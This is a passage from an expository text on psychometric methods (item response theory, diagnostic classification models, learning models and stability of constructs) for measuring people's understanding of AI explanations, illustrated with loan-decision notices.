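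The same reasoning applies to the explanations. A study that compares one notice from each of two methods can show that one notice is better than the other. Researchers need several notices from each method, written for different models, to conclude that one method is better.

This makes the studies larger, and the variance estimates are imprecise when there are only a few cases or notices. The theory also doesn't identify what makes people differ, so the 0.030 in the table could come from understanding, patience or reading ability.

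### Item response theory

Item response theory describes how a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the person and the question. In one common version, the chance is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates people with ability above b from people with ability below it. If a is 1, someone with an ability of 0.5 has a 62% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0 and a 27% chance with a difficulty of 1.5.

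This version doesn't suit most forward simulation tests, because it can predict a 27% chance of a correct answer, while someone guessing between "accept" and "reject" has a 50% chance. Researchers can add a floor of 50%, which raises the two chances to 81% and 63%. But for someone whose ability matches the question's difficulty, a two-option question provides only a third as much information as one that people can't guess. A test made of such questions has to be about three times as long to be equally precise.

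The model's main advantage for repeated measurement is that people can answer different questions and still get scores on the same scale. Once researchers know the difficulty of 60 loan applications, they can use a different 20 in each of three sessions. Participants then can't do better by remembering their earlier answers, although they may still have learned from the first test. The model also gives a separate margin of error for each level of ability, which helps a bank decide whether a loan officer is above the pass mark.

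A related model for questionnaires can sometimes detect a changed standard. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the answer to an item as

X = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the property, λ is how strongly the item reflects it, α is the item's baseline and ε is noise. They use the equation to argue against giving AI systems psychological tests made for humans, but it also applies to people before and after training. Suppose training makes loan officers stricter about "I understand how the model works" but not about "I know which inputs count most". The first item's α will fall relative to the second's, and researchers can see that its meaning has changed. If officers become equally strict about every item, the model can't distinguish this from a loss of understanding.

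Estimating all these quantities usually takes hundreds of participants. The simplest models also assume that the questions depend on a single ability and are otherwise unrelated, which isn't true of four questions about the same application. One way to check these assumptions is to look for negative correlations between questions, which the models rule out. The loan decisions in the study of conversational explanations would probably fail this check, because following the AI helped participants on some applications and hurt them on others.

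Psychometricians disagree about how much these models improve on counting correct answers. Critics of totals, including Daniel McNeish and Robert Mislevy, worry that researchers will add up answers without checking what those answers have in common. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy*, reply that if an item response model fits, a total usually puts people in about the right order. They add that such models usually fit poorly when researchers test their assumptions seriously. The models therefore probably improve little on a total when everyone answers the same questions in a single test. They help more when people answer different questions in different sessions.

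### Diagnostic classification models

Some AI systems follow a rule that people either discover or don't, and a continuous scale may be the wrong way to describe how well people understand such a system. Diagnostic classification models instead sort people into groups. The simplest version has two groups and three parameters: the share of people who know the rule, how often they answer correctly, and how often everyone else does.

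In the invented example above, half the participants know the rule and get 90% of answers right, while the rest get 50%. The first figure is below 100% because people who know the rule can still slip, and some cases may be ambiguous even to them. Baer and colleagues think some of their charts may have been ambiguous in this way. The chance that a participant knows the rule depends on her score as follows.

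| Correct answers out of 20 | Chance that she has the rule |
|---|---|
| 13 | 3% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 15 | 68% |
| 16 | 95% |

If the researchers decide that everyone with 15 or more correct answers knows the rule, they will classify about 98% of people correctly. Yet the test's reliability is only 0.82, near the bottom of the range that Sijtsma and Pfadt describe as typical for diagnosing individuals. Reliability understates how useful the test is here because the true scores of people who know the rule and people who don't are eight points apart, with none near the pass mark.

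These percentages are valid only if everyone belongs to one of the two groups. An applicant who has noticed only that the AI rejects people with missed payments might get 70% right. The two-group model would still assign her to one of the groups, often with high probability. Partial rules like hers may be common. In Baer and colleagues' study, scores formed two clusters when highlights were fully accurate, but at 85% overlap they were widely spread without clear clusters. At 85% overlap, a misplaced highlight could still mislead a participant who knew the rule, so it would be unrealistic to assume that everyone who knows the rule has the same success rate.

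More groups can represent partial knowledge, but their number grows quickly. With five separate rules, there are 32 possible combinations of rules a user might know, and researchers have to specify in advance which rules each question requires. This is manageable for an AI constructed with a known rule. For a real loan model with dozens of interacting inputs, researchers would have to guess what rules there are to understand.

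### Models of learning across trials

The models above mostly describe what people know at the time of a test. A learning model describes how they got there. In one of the simplest, everyone starts without the rule and has the same small chance, r, of discovering it on each practice trial. After t trials, the share of people who have it is

1 − (1 − r)^t

If r is 3.5%, 30% of people have learned the rule after 10 trials and 51% after 20. Average accuracy rises smoothly from 50% to 62% and then to 70%, although each person's accuracy jumps from 50% to 90% when they learn the rule. A graph of averages therefore can't show whether people learn gradually or suddenly.

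The spread of the final scores is more informative. If everyone had improved gradually to 70%, scores on a 20-question test would have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If half had jumped to 90% and the rest had stayed at 50%, it would be about 22. In Baer and colleagues' group with accurate highlights, it was 24, which rules out everyone improving gradually to 70% but not gradual learning at very different speeds. The order of each person's mistakes could separate sudden from gradual learning, because people who learn suddenly should stay near 50% until they discover the rule. Baer and colleagues recorded every practice answer and released their data, so other researchers could check this. When participants were asked how their approach had changed, most said that they had used trial and error, had not changed their approach, or had found no pattern.

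Learning models also show why the length of practice matters when researchers compare explanations. Suppose a better notice doubles r to 7%. After 20 trials, 77% of its readers have found the rule, compared with 51% of those who read the original notice, a gap of 26 points. After 60 trials the gap is only 11 points, because most people have found the rule with either notice. Researchers who use long practice could therefore conclude that the notices hardly differ, although one teaches people twice as fast.

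Models that estimate learning rates need a long series of practice trials with feedback, which real users rarely get. Twenty right-or-wrong answers are enough to estimate an average learning rate for a group, but not a separate rate for each person. Forgetting adds another unknown, which researchers can estimate only by testing people again later.

### Is there anything stable to model?

Researchers who favour these models can argue that changing scores are no reason to give up on understanding as a construct. A patient's temperature also changes from hour to hour, but doctors still treat it as a quantity. On this view, if someone learns, forgets or becomes stricter, researchers should include that change in the model and measure what is left.

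The opposing view is that a question like "How well do you understand this model?" may have no answer until someone asks it. In 1992 the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued similarly that people often have no settled view on a political issue and answer a survey from whatever considerations come to mind. An applicant might likewise think of the two reasons in the notice if the previous question was about the notice, and of her confusion about credit scores if it was about credit scores. On this view, there is no real level of understanding behind her two answers for researchers to find.

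Classical test theory is compatible with both views. Mr Brown had no settled opinion of the United Nations, but he still had a true score, which described how he tended to respond to one question under one set of conditions.

*Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* discusses a middle position based on network models, in which answers correlate because the things they describe influence each other. For example, insomnia causes fatigue, and fatigue makes it hard to concentrate, so the three can correlate without an underlying level of depression causing them all. A total score can then summarize the network's overall state, as a stock index does for a market. In a simulation of 500 people, each with a different network of ten parts, total scores ranked people's average states in roughly the right order. But the simulation assumed that each person has a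 fixed network, so it couldn't test whether real people do.

Reliability coefficients can't establish whether users' answers reflect a stable understanding or are made up on the spot. A person who makes up an answer from the nearest cues will give much the same answer whenever the cues are the same, so alpha and the retest correlation can both be high. Low retest correlations don't rule out a stable understanding, because researchers can use latent state-trait theory to attribute the instability to the occasion. To test the two views, researchers need to deliberately vary the cues and questions and state beforehand what each view predicts.

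| What the researchers do | Result that favours a stable quantity | Result that favours answers made on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same people about the model twice, after different preceding questions | Averages may shift, but mostly the same people score high | Different people score high, depending on what came before |
| Use earlier scores to predict answers to a new kind of question | Earlier scores predict well, even when the questions share no wording or cases | Scores predict well only when the questions share cues |
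| Divide the variance by person, question and context | Most of the reliable variance belongs to the person | Most of it belongs to combinations of person, question and context |

The first study would need a comparison group that answers twice after the same preceding questions, to show how much people's positions change through noise alone.

Whether answers reflect something stable may depend on the measure. Someone who has discovered that peaks mean class A can probably apply this rule whatever the previous question was, so predictions about a simple rule plausibly reflect a stable quantity, or at least membership in a stable group. Ratings of understanding are more likely to be made up on the spot, because people lower them after trying to explain a mechanism, sometimes even for things they were not asked to explain. But this evidence is indirect, and it also fits people having a stable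 but inflated opinion of their understanding, which trying to explain corrects.

Researchers can compare two notices without knowing whether readers retrieve their understanding from memory or put it together as they answer. If the notices are assigned at random and readers of one make more correct predictions, that notice caused the improvement in either case. But if readers put their understanding together as they answer, researchers can't assume that the same notice would also do better with differently worded questions.
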